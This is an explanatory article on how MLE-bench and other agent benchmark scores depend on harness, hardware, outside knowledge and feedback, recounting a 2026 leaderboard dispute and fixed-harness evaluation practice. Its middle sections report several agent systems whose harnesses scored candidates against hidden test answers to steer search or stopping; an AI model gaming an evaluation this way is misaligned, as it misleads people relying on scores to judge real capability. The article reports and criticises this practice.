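# How to attribute and report the system behind AI agent results on machine learning benchmarks

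## What produces an agent's score on a machine learning benchmark

A machine learning benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of machine learning engineering problems that are graded automatically. The agent gets a dataset and a description of what to predict, writes and runs code for some hours, then submits a file of predictions. Researchers and companies publish the scores, usually beside the name of a language model, and many readers take them to measure how well that model could do an engineer's job.

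A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Other software, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many papers), has to give it the task, run the code it writes, return the results and end the session. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding assistants, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. It counts everything except the model as harness: the loop that alternates model calls with actions, the tools, the handling of context, the safety controls, any coordination of sub-agents, and the points where users can add extensions. An "evaluation harness" is the separate testing software that gives a finished agent its tasks.

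An agent's score depends on its model and harness, how long it may run, what hardware it runs on, what outside knowledge it can use, and what it learns about its own performance during the run. Together, these make up the agent system. There is disagreement about how much of a score to credit to each part, and about how much a published result must disclose for anyone to tell.

### MLE-bench and its default conditions

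The most widely used example is MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024. It draws on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) began with 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those organised by Kaggle's users, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. The tasks cover text, images, sound and tables. The researchers graded each competition by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. They put 22 competitions at under two hours, 38 at two to ten hours and 15 at more than ten. The 22 easiest form MLE-bench Lite, a subset that costs less to run.

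Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test sets private after a contest closes. In those cases Chan and colleagues split a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. They also wrote local grading code that finds where a submission would have placed on the contest's private leaderboard, the final ranking of the human teams, and applies Kaggle's medal rules. Bronze goes to the top 40% in contests with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 places in contests with 250 to 999, and the top 10% in contests with 1,000 or more. The main score is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent would have earned at least bronze. The comparison with humans is approximate, since the test data usually differ and the agents have newer tools than the original entrants.

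By default, an agent gets 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. One pass over the 75 competitions therefore takes 1,800 GPU-hours. Developers may change the time limit or hardware if they report the change. The same agent can do well on one run and badly on the next, so the maintainers advise running it at least three times with different random seeds and reporting the mean and standard error.

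### One task in AIDE

In *aptos2019-blindness-detection*, one of the Lite competitions, agents must grade the severity of diabetic eye disease in photographs of retinas on a five-step scale. Kaggle published 3,662 labelled photographs, and MLE-bench holds back a tenth of them as its hidden test set. Every agent finds the task description and the images in one folder and must save its predictions as submission.csv in another. It can have a server check the file's format any number of times, but the server gives no score. The rules forbid writing predictions by hand or looking up other people's solutions.

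*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent harness built specifically for machine learning tasks. It treats each task as a search through possible programs. The harness stores every program it has tried in a tree, and each request it sends to the model is to draft a new program, debug a broken one, or improve a working one.

On the retina task, the AIDE harness first sends the model the description and a short preview of the data, and asks for a brief plan and a complete Python program. The model might write a script that trains an image classifier on most of the labelled photographs and prints its score on the rest. The harness runs the script, and a language model then reads the printed output and reports whether the program failed and what validation score it reached (Ko, Wang and colleagues, *MLE-World*, 2026). The harness starts by asking for several independent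 drafts. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) documents a version that asks for five. After that, the harness sends a crashed script back to the model with its error messages, up to a set number of repairs. If nothing needs repair, it sends back the best working script and asks for exactly one "atomic" change, such as a different optimiser, so that the next score shows the effect of that change. When time runs out, the harness submits the predictions of the program with the best validation score.

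Jiang and colleagues write one round of this as

$$s_n = f(s, \Sigma(T_{n-1})), \qquad v_n = h(s_n), \qquad s \leftarrow \pi(T_n).$$

Here $T$ is the tree, $s$ the program being revised, $\Sigma$ a summary of earlier attempts, $f$ the step that writes new code, $h$ the evaluation and $\pi$ the rule that picks the next program to work on. The model under test is used inside $f$. The rule $\pi$ is hard-coded, and $\Sigma$ limits the model's information about earlier attempts to scores, settings and debugging hints. Both the harness and the model contribute to $h$. The harness runs the program and compares the scores, but the model's code chooses the validation split and computes the score on it.

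The name "AIDE" does not fully specify an agent. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* describes a random choice between debugging and improving after the agent has written its drafts. Chan and colleagues set the probability of debugging to 1 and the maximum debugging depth to 20. They also changed the code to treat a program that writes no submission file as broken. Their text limits a run to 500 programs, but their list of settings allows 2,000 steps. They used GPT-4o to read the program outputs, whichever model they were testing. They expected this to matter little because the step is mostly formatting, and they were probably right, but the system listed in their results as "AIDE with Claude 3.5 Sonnet" used two models.

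### The same task in a general coding assistant

Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenHands are general coding assistants built around a loop. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a shell command or a file edit. The harness carries it out, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Rombaut (2026) found in *Inside the Scaffold* that seven of thirteen open-source coding agents use this alternation of reasoning and acting, known as ReAct, as their main control structure. The rest of the harness varies widely in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, Barbaste and colleagues' smallest case, has roughly 100 lines of Python and a shell as its only tool, while Claude Code offers the model 43 tools.

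The basic loop has no drafts, tree or validation scores, so the agent will try several approaches to the retina task and keep the best only if the model itself proposes this. For example, in a run from *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), the model GLM 5.2 worked in one continuing session in OpenCode, an open-source assistant. It trained an ensemble of classifiers and used the ensemble's predictions on the unlabelled test photographs as extra training labels. It gave those photographs a weight of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the labelled ones, and repeated the procedure over several rounds. It then searched up to 324 combinations of training round and image resolution to choose the members of the final ensemble. Another model, Kimi K3, arrived at the same technique in the same harness and built a simpler version.

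Brilliantov and colleagues modified OpenCode for the benchmark. They replaced its shell tool with their own and added tools for registering submissions, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. They also added a short message that tells the model to continue whenever it stops early, and the prompt included some general advice on method. These additions are small compared with AIDE's search, but an unmodified assistant would lack them.

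The table sets out who makes which decision, taking the coding assistant without such additions.

| Decision | AIDE | General coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which earlier attempt to build on | Harness, by a fixed rule | Model |
| How large the next change should be | Harness: one change per improvement | Model |
| What the change consists of | Model | Model |
| What the model sees of earlier work | Harness: a summary of scores, settings and errors | Both: the running conversation, plus any file the model reopens |
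| How to set validation data aside | Model, within each program | Model, which can keep one split for the whole session |
| When to stop | Harness, at the time or step limit | Model, unless a limit comes first |
| Which predictions to submit | Harness: best validation score | Model: the file it leaves in the folder |

The third row is important because the machine learning ideas come from the model even in AIDE, whose rules govern the order and size of the steps. The harness also controls much of what happens in the right-hand column. When a session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, the harness shortens or discards some of it. It also limits how long a command may run and which commands are allowed. Even a small harness choice, such as when a run stops, can affect the score. Chan and colleagues found that OpenHands runs tended to end early, sometimes within minutes, although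 the prompt asked the agent to keep improving for the full 24 hours. AIDE's loop keeps prompting the model until time is up, so a model's tendency to declare itself finished can lower its score in OpenHands but has little effect in AIDE.

### Writing the conditions into the score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, give this dependence a compact notation: $B(M, H)$ is the benchmark score of model $M$ in harness $H$. Behind every such number, they point out, lie choices about how to build the context, handle tool calls, parse replies, retry, summarise and stop. A score beside a model's name alone is a value of this function with one of its arguments missing. For machine learning tasks the list of arguments should be longer:

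$$B(M, H \mid \text{budget}, \text{outside knowledge}, \text{feedback}).$$

The computing budget strongly affects an agent's score because trying an idea means training a model. AIDE runs each program in its tree once, so faster hardware can allow more attempts in the same 24 hours. Brilliantov and colleagues also ran for 24 hours, but their hardware differed from the default. They used an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of main memory. The default also doesn't limit how much text the model may read and write. One pass over the 75 competitions with OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE used 127.5 million input tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and 15 million output tokens, and the benchmark would allow another developer to use ten times as many.

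Outside knowledge is harder to assign to one part of the system. Kaggle competitions are public, so a model may have learned from the winners' write-ups during training, and that knowledge counts as the model's. A developer can also put advice into the harness. Brilliantov and colleagues tested eight optional written "skills" that the model could open for guidance, such as how to get a strong baseline with few resources or when to abandon an approach that has stopped improving. Another optional tool searched an online library of pretrained models. A technique for grading retinal images could come from the model's weights, a prompt or a web page, and the score would be the same. Chan and colleagues therefore ask developers to report whether the agent had internet access and whether its prompts contained partial or complete Kaggle solutions.

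Feedback is the information an agent system gets during the run about the quality of its work. On MLE-bench, the format checker gives no score, so an agent has to estimate its own performance from training data it has set aside. *MLE-Dojo* (2025), an interactive environment for machine learning agents, can run AIDE with the actual competition score, or a score based on human rankings, in place of AIDE's usual signal. This changes what the search optimizes but not the search logic. When such a score comes from the hidden test set, the agent can pick the program that best suits that set, and part of the gain may be luck that would not carry over to new data. Developers can introduce the same advantage after the run by reporting the submission with the best hidden test score instead of the one with the best validation score. Brilliantov and colleagues report both separately and call selection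 by test score "oracle" selection.

### When effects add up, and when they interact

If a score depends on both $M$ and $H$, it is natural to ask how much each contributes. The question has a clean answer only if the effects add up, meaning that a change of harness is worth the same number of points to every model. Suppose two models each run in two harnesses under otherwise equal conditions, with these invented medal rates:

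| | Additive case: harness 1 | Additive case: harness 2 | Interacting case: harness 1 | Interacting case: harness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 56% |
| Model B | 50% | 60% | 50% | 44% |

In the additive case, harness 2 adds ten points to either model's score, and model B scores twenty points higher than model A in either harness. Any three of the four scores therefore determine the fourth. In the interacting case, harness 2 raises model A's score by 26 points and lowers model B's by six. This reverses their ranking, so which model is better depends on the harness.

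*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and harnesses on medical tasks, gives the general definitions. Let $\mu$ be the average of all scores in the grid. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is a model's average across harnesses minus $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is a harness's average across models minus $\mu$. The interaction is whatever remains of a pair's average score $\bar{y}_{mh}$:

$$\gamma_{mh} = \bar{y}_{mh} - (\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h).$$

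*Harness-Bench* (2026) computes the same quantity by subtracting the row average and the column average from each cell and adding the overall average. For model A in harness 2 of the interacting case, this gives 56 − 43 − 50 + 45 = 8. The pair scores eight points higher than expected from the model's and the harness's average scores.

Zhang and colleagues plausibly suggest that such remainders arise because a harness that makes the model check its own work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. Other causes are mundane software incompatibilities. MLEvolve, another purpose-built research agent, requested structured replies by forcing the model to call a named tool. Brilliantov and colleagues served GLM 5.2 with software that did not let the model write out its reasoning during a forced call, and every such call failed with a server error until they changed the setting.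 Forced calls work reliably with other serving software. A low score from that pairing would have reflected the incompatibility rather than the general quality of MLEvolve or GLM 5.2.

Interactions can also result from the limits of the scale. A medal rate cannot exceed 100%, so a model that already wins medals in 95% of competitions cannot gain ten points from a better harness, however well the two suit each other. The decomposition also does not settle how to divide the credit between model and harness. *MedicalHarness* adds the interaction to the harness effect and calls the sum the "harness share", but it would be equally logical to add the interaction to the model effect, since it depends on both.

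With a single run per model-harness pair, nobody can distinguish an eight-point interaction from chance, which is another reason to repeat runs with different seeds. But even a hundred runs of one pair would only give a precise value of $B(M, H)$. They would not be enough to estimate $\alpha_m$, $\beta_h$ or $\gamma_{mh}$, which requires running other models in the same harness and the same model in other harnesses.

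## How the MLE-bench leaderboard identifies its entries

OpenAI keeps the public MLE-bench leaderboard as a table on the front page of the benchmark's GitHub repository. To add a result, a team opens a pull request (a proposed change to the repository) with a new row for the table and the grading reports from its runs, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. The table changed several times in early 2026, so statements about it need dates. An archived copy from April 2026 shows the table before a dispute led the maintainers to rearrange it. That copy has 26 entries, the newest from 14 February.

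### What a row records

The leaderboard has eleven columns: the agent's name, the model or models, four medal rates, the running time, the date, and three marks for known leakage, source code and grading reports. The medal rates cover the three difficulty levels and the full set, and each is given as a mean with its standard error.

The model column does not always identify the models. It reads "undisclosed" for Neo multi-agent, which scored 34.22%. For Disarray, which tops the archived copy with 77.78%, it lists two Claude models from Anthropic, GPT-5.2-Codex from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, but not what each model did. According to footnotes, PiEvolve and Leeroo use Gemini 3 Pro for most of the work and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini for some modules, while Operand uses GPT-5 with light assistance from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus. The row for AIDE with Claude 3.5 Sonnet has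 no such footnote, although GPT-4o read the program outputs in those runs.

Running time affects scores enough to justify its own column on the leaderboard. PiEvolve appears twice with the same models, scoring 52.0% after 12 hours and 61.33% after 24. Neo ran for 36 hours, compared with the benchmark's default of 24.

The leakage mark depends on what teams report. Some competitions have data files that give away test answers, such as a field in *random-acts-of-pizza* that reveals the outcome. Since 24 April 2025 the maintainers have ticked the leakage column when a team notes that its agent used leaked test labels. A dash means only that the team reported no such use. In the archived copy, only Disarray and LoongFlow have ticks, and the objection to them was that their agents received scores from the grader during the run, not that they used leaked labels.

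All 26 entries have a tick for grading reports, and 14 have one for source code. A grading report shows how an agent's predictions scored on each competition, but not how the agent produced them.

### What a row leaves out

The leaderboard has no column for hardware, outside knowledge, cost or test-set feedback, apart from the leakage mark. Teams describe their hardware in their pull requests and in a separate file in the repository, so readers who look there can often find it.

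MLEvolve and PiEvolve both have an overall medal rate of 61.33% on the leaderboard, but MLEvolve took 12 hours and PiEvolve took 24. According to a reader's audit in March 2026, MLEvolve ran on an H200, a newer GPU than PiEvolve's H100, and had a prepared store of machine learning knowledge that PiEvolve lacked. Readers can't tell from the two rows how much of the time saved came from MLEvolve's search method.

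Cost would be easy to add to the leaderboard, but teams would have to agree on what to count. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper on a newer research agent, reports each run's language model cost up to its first medal, or for the whole run if it won none. This excludes spending after the medal, so it can understate the cost of a full run.

The leaderboard also doesn't mark whether a harness is a purpose-built research agent or a general coding assistant. In the archived copy, the one clear general coding assistant is OpenHands with GPT-4o, which scored 4.89% in one of OpenAI's own runs from October 2024. MLAB is harder to classify. Chan and colleagues call it general-purpose, but it comes from MLAgentBench, an earlier benchmark of machine learning experiments. Thesis, an entry that used GPT-5-Codex, has no published code or paper, so its harness could be either type.

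### Two entries with test-set feedback

The dispute began in February 2026, when hundredwz (2026) submitted three runs of LoongFlow in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. LoongFlow is a research agent that evolves a population of candidate programs. Another GitHub user, AtrixTang, pointed to published code that graded each candidate against the hidden test answers. LoongFlow then used the score to guide its evolution. AtrixTang considered this equivalent to training on the test set, because the longer the agent ran, the more it could learn about the answers. Human Kaggle competitors must choose their final model without seeing its private score.

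A third user, JunnHuo, replied that nobody could check whether teams with private code did the same, and suggested that the leaderboard mark which entries have open code and which avoid test-set feedback. AtrixTang answered that disclosing a method doesn't make it valid and asked for a separate leaderboard. The maintainer joe-needham noted that submissions did not have to include source code or full details of the method, and merged the submission on 20 February. In the thread, hundredwz pointed readers to the generated code but did not answer the objection.

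Disarray's team had reported test-set feedback in its submission but had not published code showing how the agent used it. At first, Disarray and LoongFlow both stayed in the main table with ticks in the leakage column. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, an independent registry of results, described Disarray's 77.78% in March 2026 as the state of the art without mentioning test-set feedback. By 23 March, joe-needham had moved both entries to a separate table called "Additional Submissions".

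### The audit of March 2026

On 23 March a GitHub user called timeleft-- complained that the maintainers had applied this separation inconsistently. The user had gone through the code, papers and pull requests behind the 28 entries left on the main board and the two in the separate table.

The hardware ranged from one V100 GPU with 12 processor cores to two H100s with 48 cores, and running times ranged from 12 to 36 hours. The auditor listed only seven of the 28 entries as using the benchmark's default machine, and OpenAI produced six of those in 2024. The auditor estimated that the two H100s had up to seven times the computing power of the V100. The estimate compares peak speeds, so an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a language model or loading data would gain less.

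According to the auditor, 15 of the 28 entries used outside knowledge, and it was impossible to tell whether three others did. Some agents searched the web during the run for strong models and winning solutions. Others came with a library of recommended models. The auditor provided no logs showing that an agent had retrieved a solution to the competition it was working on, but it is reasonable to worry that this happened. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied how agents use lessons from related tasks, found that papers on such systems rarely report whether their sources exclude the benchmark's competitions. Excluding a competition by name isn't enough, because entrants in a later contest in the same series may reuse the earlier winners' code.

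The most serious finding concerned four entries that had stayed on the main board although they appeared to use test-set feedback. Three belonged to Famou-Agent, including the board's leader at 64.44%. The only MLE-bench evaluator in its public repository graded each candidate on the hidden test set and assigned it a fitness of

$$F = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} + b,$$

where $s$ is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower scores are better, and $b$ is 0 for no medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term always lies between 0 and 1, so a candidate with a medal can never rank below one without. A search that used this formula would aim directly at the quantity the leaderboard reports.

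The fourth entry was Leeroo, at 50.67%. Its harness, KAPSO, graded every valid submission on the test set and stopped the run once one had earned a medal. The auditor treated this yes-or-no signal as milder than a continuous score, but it can still raise the medal rate substantially. Suppose an agent makes up to ten submissions, each with an independent 10% chance of a medal. It would win a medal 10% of the time if it had to choose one submission without test information, but $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ of the time if it could stop at the first medal. Real submissions resemble one another, so the actual gain would be smaller.

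The auditor found complete code for only 15 of the 28 entries, partial material for eight, and neither code nor a technical report for five. The last two counts differ slightly from the auditor's own table, which links partial material for nine entries and leaves only Thesis and Neo without any code or paper. Six of the auditor's 21 "no" judgements about test-set feedback relied on a paper alone.

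The table below combines the board's figures for nine entries with the auditor's findings on hardware, outside knowledge and feedback.

| Entry | Models listed | Medal rate | Hours | GPU | Outside knowledge | Test-set feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | Four, from three companies | 77.78% | 24 | 1 A100 | Unverifiable | Yes, by its own report |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 64.44% | 24 | 1 A800 | Yes | Yes, from code |
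| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 62.67% | 24 | 2 H100 | Yes | No, from paper |
| LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.66% | 24 | 2 A10 or 2 H20 | No | Yes |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.33% | 12 | 1 H200 | Yes | No, from code |
| PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 61.33% | 24 | 1 H100 | No | No, from paper |
| Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 50.67% | 24 | 1 H100 | Yes | Yes, from paper and code |
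| Operand | GPT-5, with helper models | 39.56% | 24 | 1 A10 | No | No, from paper and code |
| Neo | Undisclosed | 34.22% | 36 | 1 A100 | Unverifiable | Unverifiable |

### What the teams answered

Famou-Agent's team had already denied the central charge, writing in the discussion of its pull request that the agent used "feedback solely from an independently partitioned validation set". The auditor replied that none of the repository's 86 commits contained code to score on a validation set, and that the team had emptied the repository on 15 March, after the first complaints about test-set feedback. This is strong evidence about the published code but weaker evidence about the runs on the leaderboard because, as a member of a rival team pointed out, the link led to the first version of Famou-Agent and not to the version submitted. Leeroo's team had disclosed its stopping rule in the KAPSO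 paper.

Readers scrutinized another team's results before they reached the leaderboard. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung submitted three runs of Cobra Agent, a closed system from the company Dalpha that would have taken first place on the main board. According to the pull request, Cobra had chosen its submissions by internal cross-validation and received no test scores. Readers looked for anomalies in the grading reports. In AI4Code, a contest to order the cells of a programming notebook, Cobra scored between 0.855 and 0.861, above the bronze threshold of 0.853. No other agent had exceeded 0.836.

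When readers asked for evidence, Dalpha published some of the code that Cobra had written. One reader noticed that Cobra checked its files with the full grading command, which outputs scores and medals, although MLE-bench provides a checker that hides them. BenMyoung answered that Cobra's tool discarded the output and told the agent only whether the file was valid. The team had started with that command because it was convenient. A run might call it anywhere from five times or fewer to more than twenty times. Dalpha did not release the logs or the function that ran the command, so outsiders could not confirm BenMyoung's explanation.

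Another reader found that the published AI4Code programs shared six design choices with the contest's winning solution from 2022. The reader asked whether the harness contained any advice specific to the competition, but did not allege cheating, since a language model could have learned the solution in training. BenMyoung did not answer that question in the thread. More columns on the board would have shown readers Dalpha's answers, but readers could have confirmed them only with logs or complete code.

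### Separate boards or more columns

AtrixTang wanted a separate board for agents with test-set feedback, because their scores measure how well a search can exploit an answer key. The auditor wanted a single board with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback, like the existing column for running time. The auditor said nobody had shown that feedback raised scores more than a sevenfold hardware advantage did.

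That is true, but it doesn't answer AtrixTang's objection. Faster hardware helps an agent build a better model, and an engineer could buy the same hardware. Nobody has the answers to new data, so a gain from test-set feedback, however small, is no evidence of how the model would perform in use. This is a good reason to keep such scores out of the main ranking.

The auditor's stronger argument was that separating entries this way gives teams that want a high rank a reason to publish less. The maintainers had moved one team that reported its feedback and another whose published code revealed it, while entries that nobody could check stayed on the main board. Separation is fair only if someone audits every entry, which the auditor thought impractical.

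Extra columns also rely on honest answers, but the auditor's table allows "unable to verify" as well as yes and no, so an entry that leaves out information is visibly marked. Columns alone are a weak remedy because people repeat the highest number and drop the mark beside it, as the Steel.dev listing shows. The maintainers could combine the two remedies by ranking only entries with adequate evidence that the agent saw no test scores, and showing hardware and outside knowledge for all of them.

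### The board since April 2026

The maintainers paused new submissions on 24 April 2026 and told teams to expect new criteria. On 14 May, warlockee (2026) still opened a pull request, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, to put the results of a research agent called Orze on record. warlockee first stated that the harness had not exposed signals from the held-out test set to the agent during the run, and separately that Orze had also chosen its final submissions without test scores, a point the first statement does not cover.

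Despite this careful disclosure, the score was based on the wrong set of competitions. warlockee reported medals in 20 of 22 Lite competitions from a single run, but the list included *spaceship-titanic*, which is not in Lite, instead of the New York taxi competition. Orze won gold in *spaceship-titanic* but no medal in the taxi competition, and warlockee blamed the missing medal on a fault in the grader. On the official list, Orze would have 19 medals, or 86.4%.

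Orze's and Cobra's pull requests were still open in copies of the repository from June 2026. Jin and colleagues described the pause as still in force in October and gave fairness concerns like the auditor's as one reason for it. The latest entry in the auditor's table is AIBuildAI, from 6 March, and there is no sign that the maintainers have added any entry since April.

The separation also seems to have remained. In May, warlockee found Disarray in the additional table. Famou-Agent 2.0 was still among the main results in June, when *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), a paper on reusing lessons between tasks, quoted its Lite score of 80.3% from the board. In November, Chen, Peng and colleagues wrote in *Pro² Agent* (2026) that they followed the official board in leaving out submissions with test-set feedback, but their comparison includes Famou-Agent 2.0 at 64.4% and KAPSO at 50.7%. The inconsistency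 the auditor described therefore now appears in the research literature too.

Version 2 of MLE-bench has apparently not been released. The maintainers promised it would fix faulty competitions, including those that leak answers, and add a version column to the leaderboard. Papers from August to November 2026 still use the original 75 competitions and refer to a single public leaderboard.

Since the leaderboard closed, researchers have published newer results in their own tables. Chen and colleagues list hardware and running time in theirs, except where other teams did not report them, and warn that the comparison is not controlled. The table includes 70.2% for *ScienceFlow*'s agent and 70.7% for AIBuildAI-2. Chen and colleagues' own Pro² Agent reached 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48, based on one run at each length.

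Such tables can still omit a condition that strongly affects the score. *Why Solve It Twice?* lists its agent, HASTE, beside the leaderboard's Lite results with a score of 77.3% and a time limit of 12 hours. HASTE had built up reusable skills over several phases of work, and in a single pass without them it scored only 40.9%. *Praxist* (2026), a paper on another research agent, more cautiously compares only agents run on the same pool of hardware with the same grader. It keeps these results separate from the public leaderboard because the entries there follow different run conventions.

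## The case for crediting the model, with a fixed harness or the best available one

Many people consult a benchmark to choose a language model or to find out whether a new one is dangerous. They want a score they can attribute to the model, which is hard to get from a table whose entries also differ in harness, hardware and outside help. Some evaluators therefore run every model in the same simple harness. Others look for the harness in which each model does best and treat that score as an estimate of what the model can do. The two methods can rank the same two models differently, as OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 on a benchmark of machine learning research.

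### One simple harness for every model

The best-developed reference harnesses come from software and terminal benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix reported problems in open-source Python projects. Its maintainers accept any system on their full leaderboard. For a second ranking, "Bash Only", they run every model in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human annotators checked. They explain that they created the benchmark mainly to evaluate language models, and that a common harness makes an "apples-to-apples comparison" easier.

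mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell, lacks most of the features in which harnesses differ. Each command runs as a separate process. The harness adds every command and its output to the conversation and never shortens it. As the developers describe it on the SWE-bench blog, the first version read commands out of the model's ordinary text and did not use the tool-calling interface, so it could run any model. Such a plain harness can still produce high scores: mini-swe-agent's *Mini SWE Agent*, the project's own description, gives 74% for Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified.

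When the harness stays the same, an experimenter can attribute a change in the score to the model. Mini-SWE-agent's developers had it choose at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at every step. The pair solved 39 of 50 tasks, compared with 32 for GPT-5 alone and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. Fifty tasks is a small sample, but strictly alternating between the two models also beat each model alone on the full set of 500 tasks, solving 333.

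SWE-bench's maintainers make only general fixes and prompt clarifications to the harness, and do not tune it for higher scores. Even so, they warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of the harness are not necessarily comparable. Version 2 switched to tool calling and no longer sets the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) to zero.

Terminal-Bench sets command-line tasks, some of which involve training models. *Terminus* (2025) explains why Terminal-Bench built its own agent, also called Terminus. It argues that commercial coding assistants are not "the most appropriate scientific instruments for model performance". Some assistants stop to ask the user for permission. Claude Code accepted only Anthropic's models, and a company may have designed its assistant around the strengths and limits of its own models. An assistant installed inside the test environment can also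 fail because of faults in that environment. The Terminus agent runs outside it and has one tool, a terminal session to which it sends keystrokes. At its release, the agent ranked second on the benchmark, behind Claude Code.

*Terminus 2*, the later version, requires the model to reply in a structured format with its analysis, its plan, the commands to run and whether the task is complete. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) used it to compare checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. A fixed harness suits that purpose well because only the model's weights change.

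It is harder to keep one standard harness over several years and many models, partly because the best choice depends on the tasks. SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, ran every model in SWE-agent with its default prompt. They also tried Agentless, another open-source harness, but dropped it because it had trouble editing several files and scored poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes are small, Agentless was the better choice for at least one model. GPT-4o scored 33.2% in Agentless and 23% in SWE-agent (Brand and Denain, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025).

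The standard on SWE-bench Pro has since changed. The top five entries on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, are marked as run with mini-SWE-agent. Some rows come from runs limited to 50 turns with a cost cap, and others from runs with a limit of 250 turns and no cap. GPT-5 scores 23.3% in the page's discussion of early results and 41.8% in its table. The different limits probably account for much of that gap.

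A common harness also doesn't fix tasks that are faulty or that models have already seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the Verified tasks increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen them in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro. According to Hanks's *SWE-bench Pro*, a post on a coding-tool company's blog, OpenAI later audited the public Pro tasks and withdrew that recommendation.

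### Epoch AI's recommendation

The choice of harness can affect a score more than the choice of model. Staff of Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, report in a newsletter post giving their own views that switching only the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the ten best models on the Bash Only board that month at 76.8% down to 70.0%. Both harness effects are larger than that gap between first and tenth place. If every developer picked its own harness, a reader would have little idea what a five-point lead meant.

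Epoch AI concludes that a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, but that evaluators have to use leading products such as Claude Code to assess frontier capability. It advises against customising the harness for each model because evaluators may end up improving the harness by trial and error on the test itself, and the scores become hard to compare.

Epoch AI has moved towards reporting both kinds of result. Its *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple loop with a shell and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Epoch AI chose these tools because they belong to the two leading programming interfaces for code models and other developers often adopt them. In February 2026, Epoch AI added support for Claude Code and Codex. On Terminal-Bench, it reports scores for model-agent pairs.

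A fixed harness also becomes outdated. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits that month, scores rose significantly. Epoch re-evaluated key models and now leaves results from before the upgrade out of its default graph. Re-evaluating models on a machine learning benchmark would take a lot of compute. Rerunning ten older models on MLE-bench with three seeds each, for example, would take 54,000 GPU-hours.

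### Whether a minimal harness is neutral

The obvious objection is that developers train their models to use particular tools, so a common harness will suit some models better than others. The notation from the first section makes the objection exact. If models 1 and 2 both run in harness 0, the difference between their scores is

$$B(M_1,H_0)-B(M_2,H_0) = (\alpha_1-\alpha_2) + (\gamma_{10}-\gamma_{20}).$$

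Fixing the harness cancels out its average effect, $\beta_0$, but the interactions remain. Attributing the difference to the models alone requires assuming that $\gamma_{10}$ and $\gamma_{20}$ are small or nearly equal.

In Epoch AI's runs with tools from SWE-agent, Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call the tools at all and so failed the task. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in that setup, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless.

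The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, reports a better test in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. CAIS ran all models in Terminus 2, then reran the GPT-5.4 family in OpenAI's Codex CLI to check its setup.

| Model | Terminus 2, run by CAIS | Codex CLI, run by CAIS | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
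| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

All three OpenAI models did worse in Terminus 2, by 4.2, 12.4 and 14.7 points, and CAIS found a gap of 25 points for the older GPT-5. The loss was larger for the smaller models, which fits Epoch AI's remark that harnesses matter most for weaker ones. The two Claude models scored about as well as Anthropic had reported, or better, so Claude Opus 4.6 is 6.2 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2 but 4.3 points behind it in the developers' own figures. The evidence about Claude is weaker, because CAIS did not run those models in a second harness and Anthropic's conditions may have differed in other ways.

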